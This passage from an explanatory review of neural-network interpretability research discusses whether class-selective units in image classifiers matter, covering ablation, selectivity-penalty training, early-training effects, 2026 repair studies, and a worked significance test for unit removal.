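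When they ranked each layer separately, the relation became positive for ReLU networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Removing the most informative or most selective units generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the least informative did less. They measured selectivity by how far a unit's activations on one class differ from its activations on all images. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of one FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective units also did more damage than removing random ones.

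The CIFAR-10 networks had many redundant units. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 units, the network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the highest-ranked units were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

Simpson's paradox doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately and found a negative relation in early layers and none in later ones. The remaining difference may come from the kind of network, from removing units one at a time rather than in groups, or from batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their main convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues got no clear result for networks trained with it.

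They got no clear result for sigmoid networks either, including when they set the units to their averages. Chen and colleagues' classifiers use sigmoids, so the positive relation may not apply to them. But with a single hidden layer, the readout weights and activations give the exact effect of removing a unit, so we don't need to guess its importance from its selectivity.

### Using a unit and needing such a unit

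If removing an airplane unit makes a network misclassify many airplanes, the trained network uses that unit. But training might have produced an equally good solution without an airplane unit, so the result doesn't show that the network needed one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that single-unit ablation can't determine whether such a unit was necessary, because the network's other weights developed in its presence.

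The simplest approach is to let the rest of the network adjust. In the example with two duplicate units, doubling the weight of the remaining one restores the score to 1.0. For a small classifier, one can remove a unit, refit only the readout weights and measure accuracy again. If accuracy recovers, the other units already carried the same information. If it doesn't, one can retrain the whole network with the unit fixed at zero to see whether other units can learn to replace it.

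Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, retrained networks in this way on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but removed individual weights rather than whole units. After they deleted the largest 10% of the weights, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level even after retraining. When they divided these weights into narrower groups, most groups were replaceable, and the lasting damage came from removing a small band around the largest 0.1%. A large weight can therefore be replaceable, though we can't assume the same proportions hold for units.

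Leavitt and Morcos went further and trained networks to avoid selective units from the start. They changed the training loss to

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity index)

where they averaged the index over the channels in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect test accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, changed accuracy by only about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 51.6% to 53.6% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and on Tiny ImageNet the strongest reward lowered it to about 25%.

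A network could have avoided the penalty by spreading each selective response over several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity hadn't simply shifted from single units to combinations of them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every strength of penalty, which suggests that class information near the output remained easy to extract from combinations of units.

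This exception matters for small classifiers because, with one hidden layer, every hidden unit is next to the output, and the readout has to separate the classes with a single weighted sum. The experiment shows that a network can perform well when its individual units are much less selective, but not that it can do so when its last hidden layer as a whole has no directions that separate the classes.

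### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why training produces selective units if they are mostly unnecessary. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of training on ImageNet, and divided the network into four modules, from early to late. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

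They also removed channels at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this hurt accuracy more in the early epochs than later. By the end of training, removing the most selective channels in the first three modules did less damage than removing random ones. Throughout training, removing selective channels in the last module did more damage than removing random ones.

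They then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules. With a strong penalty (α = −20), the networks ended up significantly less accurate if the penalty began at the start of training, but almost as accurate as usual if it began after five epochs. Starting it after one epoch also did almost no harm. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units help in the early stage of training, and that those remaining in the earlier modules are mostly left over from that stage.

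The evidence on timing is convincing, but the reason is less clear. With α = −1, penalising selectivity from the beginning made little difference. A penalty 20 times as strong may disrupt the first epoch in ways other than removing selective units. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs didn't improve the final network either.

Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks don't need selective units seems to apply mainly after the first epoch. The difference between modules is more useful to someone reading top inputs. In the middle of a deep network, top images that all come from one class are weak evidence that a unit is important, because the unit may be left over from early training. They are somewhat better evidence close to the output.

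### Removal and repair in 2026

Several studies from 2026 suggest better ways to choose which units to remove. Melander and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of ResNet-50 channels whose contributions to the class score tend to occur together. They then removed the leading channels of the groups most closely related to a class. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. They generally needed to remove fewer channels to make the network fail on a class when they chose channels by contribution rather than by activation.

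They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the selected channels and removing the rest. When they did this for the black widow class, the network could accurately classify only black widows. This test shows whether the selected channels are enough on their own, while removing them shows whether the network can do without them.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a pattern similar to Zhou and colleagues' in a general-purpose audio model. Zeroing the units specific to certain classes affected recognition of those classes more clearly than zeroing random units, which made little difference.

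*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of selective units that don't matter. Singh and Krishna studied a model that reconstructs radar images from partly hidden ones. Speckle, a grainy noise in radar images, makes the reconstruction worse. They found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle. They then ran a noisy image through the model and, rather than removing these units, gave them the activations they have on the clean version of the same scene.

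Repairing the speckle units made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the lost quality, whereas it should have improved the reconstruction if those units had caused the damage. Repairing 64 other units in the first layer Singh and Krishna studied recovered 44.1%. They selected these 64 by multiplying each unit's change in activation by the gradient of the reconstruction score, which estimates how much the change matters to the output. Repairing three random sets of 64 recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. When they repaired the 64 selected units but held the speckle units at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

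A change of this size in any units might have affected the output, so a control used clean activations from a different scene, scaled to change the layer's output by the same amount. These made the reconstruction worse. The 64 units must therefore carry information about the particular scene, which their response to speckle alone would not have shown. The model isn't a classifier and the units respond to noise rather than to a class, so the numbers don't apply to CIFAR-10. But the experiment is a well-controlled example of units that respond strongly to something while the output hardly depends on that response.

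### Testing a unit whose top images share a class

Most of these results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Removing a selective unit can reduce accuracy on airplanes without affecting overall accuracy, and a network can use an airplane unit even if it could have learned to classify airplanes without it. The studies still disagree about whether selective units matter more than other units in the same layer. The answer seems to depend on the activation function, batch normalisation and depth, so it doesn't establish how much a particular unit matters.

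Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend stating in advance what removing a unit should do and what result would count against its proposed role. For a feature such as curves, they suggest predicting that accuracy will fall on images with curves, and fall further the more selective the removed unit is. They also suggest comparing this drop with the drop from removing a mixture of units that responds to curves. For a unit in a CIFAR-10 network whose top inputs are all airplanes, one could predict that removing it will lower accuracy on airplanes more than on any other class, and more than removing other units with equally large contributions would.

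The results could then support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on airplanes falls more than for the comparison units | The network uses this unit for airplanes |
| It falls only when similar units are removed too | Several units share the role |
| It falls, then recovers after refitting the readout weights | The network uses the unit, but other units carry the same information |
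| It stays the same, and another class loses accuracy | The top inputs suggested the wrong role |
| No class loses accuracy, even after group removals | There is no evidence that the network relies on the unit |

It is important to check whether a small change in accuracy after removing a unit could be due to chance. Suppose the test set has 1,000 airplanes, and removing the unit makes the network wrong on 30 that it previously got right and right on 10 that it previously got wrong. Accuracy on airplanes falls by two percentage points, and overall accuracy by only 0.2 points if nothing else changes. If the removal had no tendency to help or harm, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 cases. But someone who tests 60 units on ten classes makes 600 such comparisons and should expect one or two splits like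 this by chance. It is therefore important to choose the unit and class before looking at the results, or to confirm the loss on images not used to make that choice.

This check doesn't work for a yes-or-no classifier when a unit with a positive weight is set to zero, because all the changes on airplanes then go in the same direction. One can solve this by first refitting the offset so that the classifier accepts as many images as before, then counting how many airplanes it still accepts.
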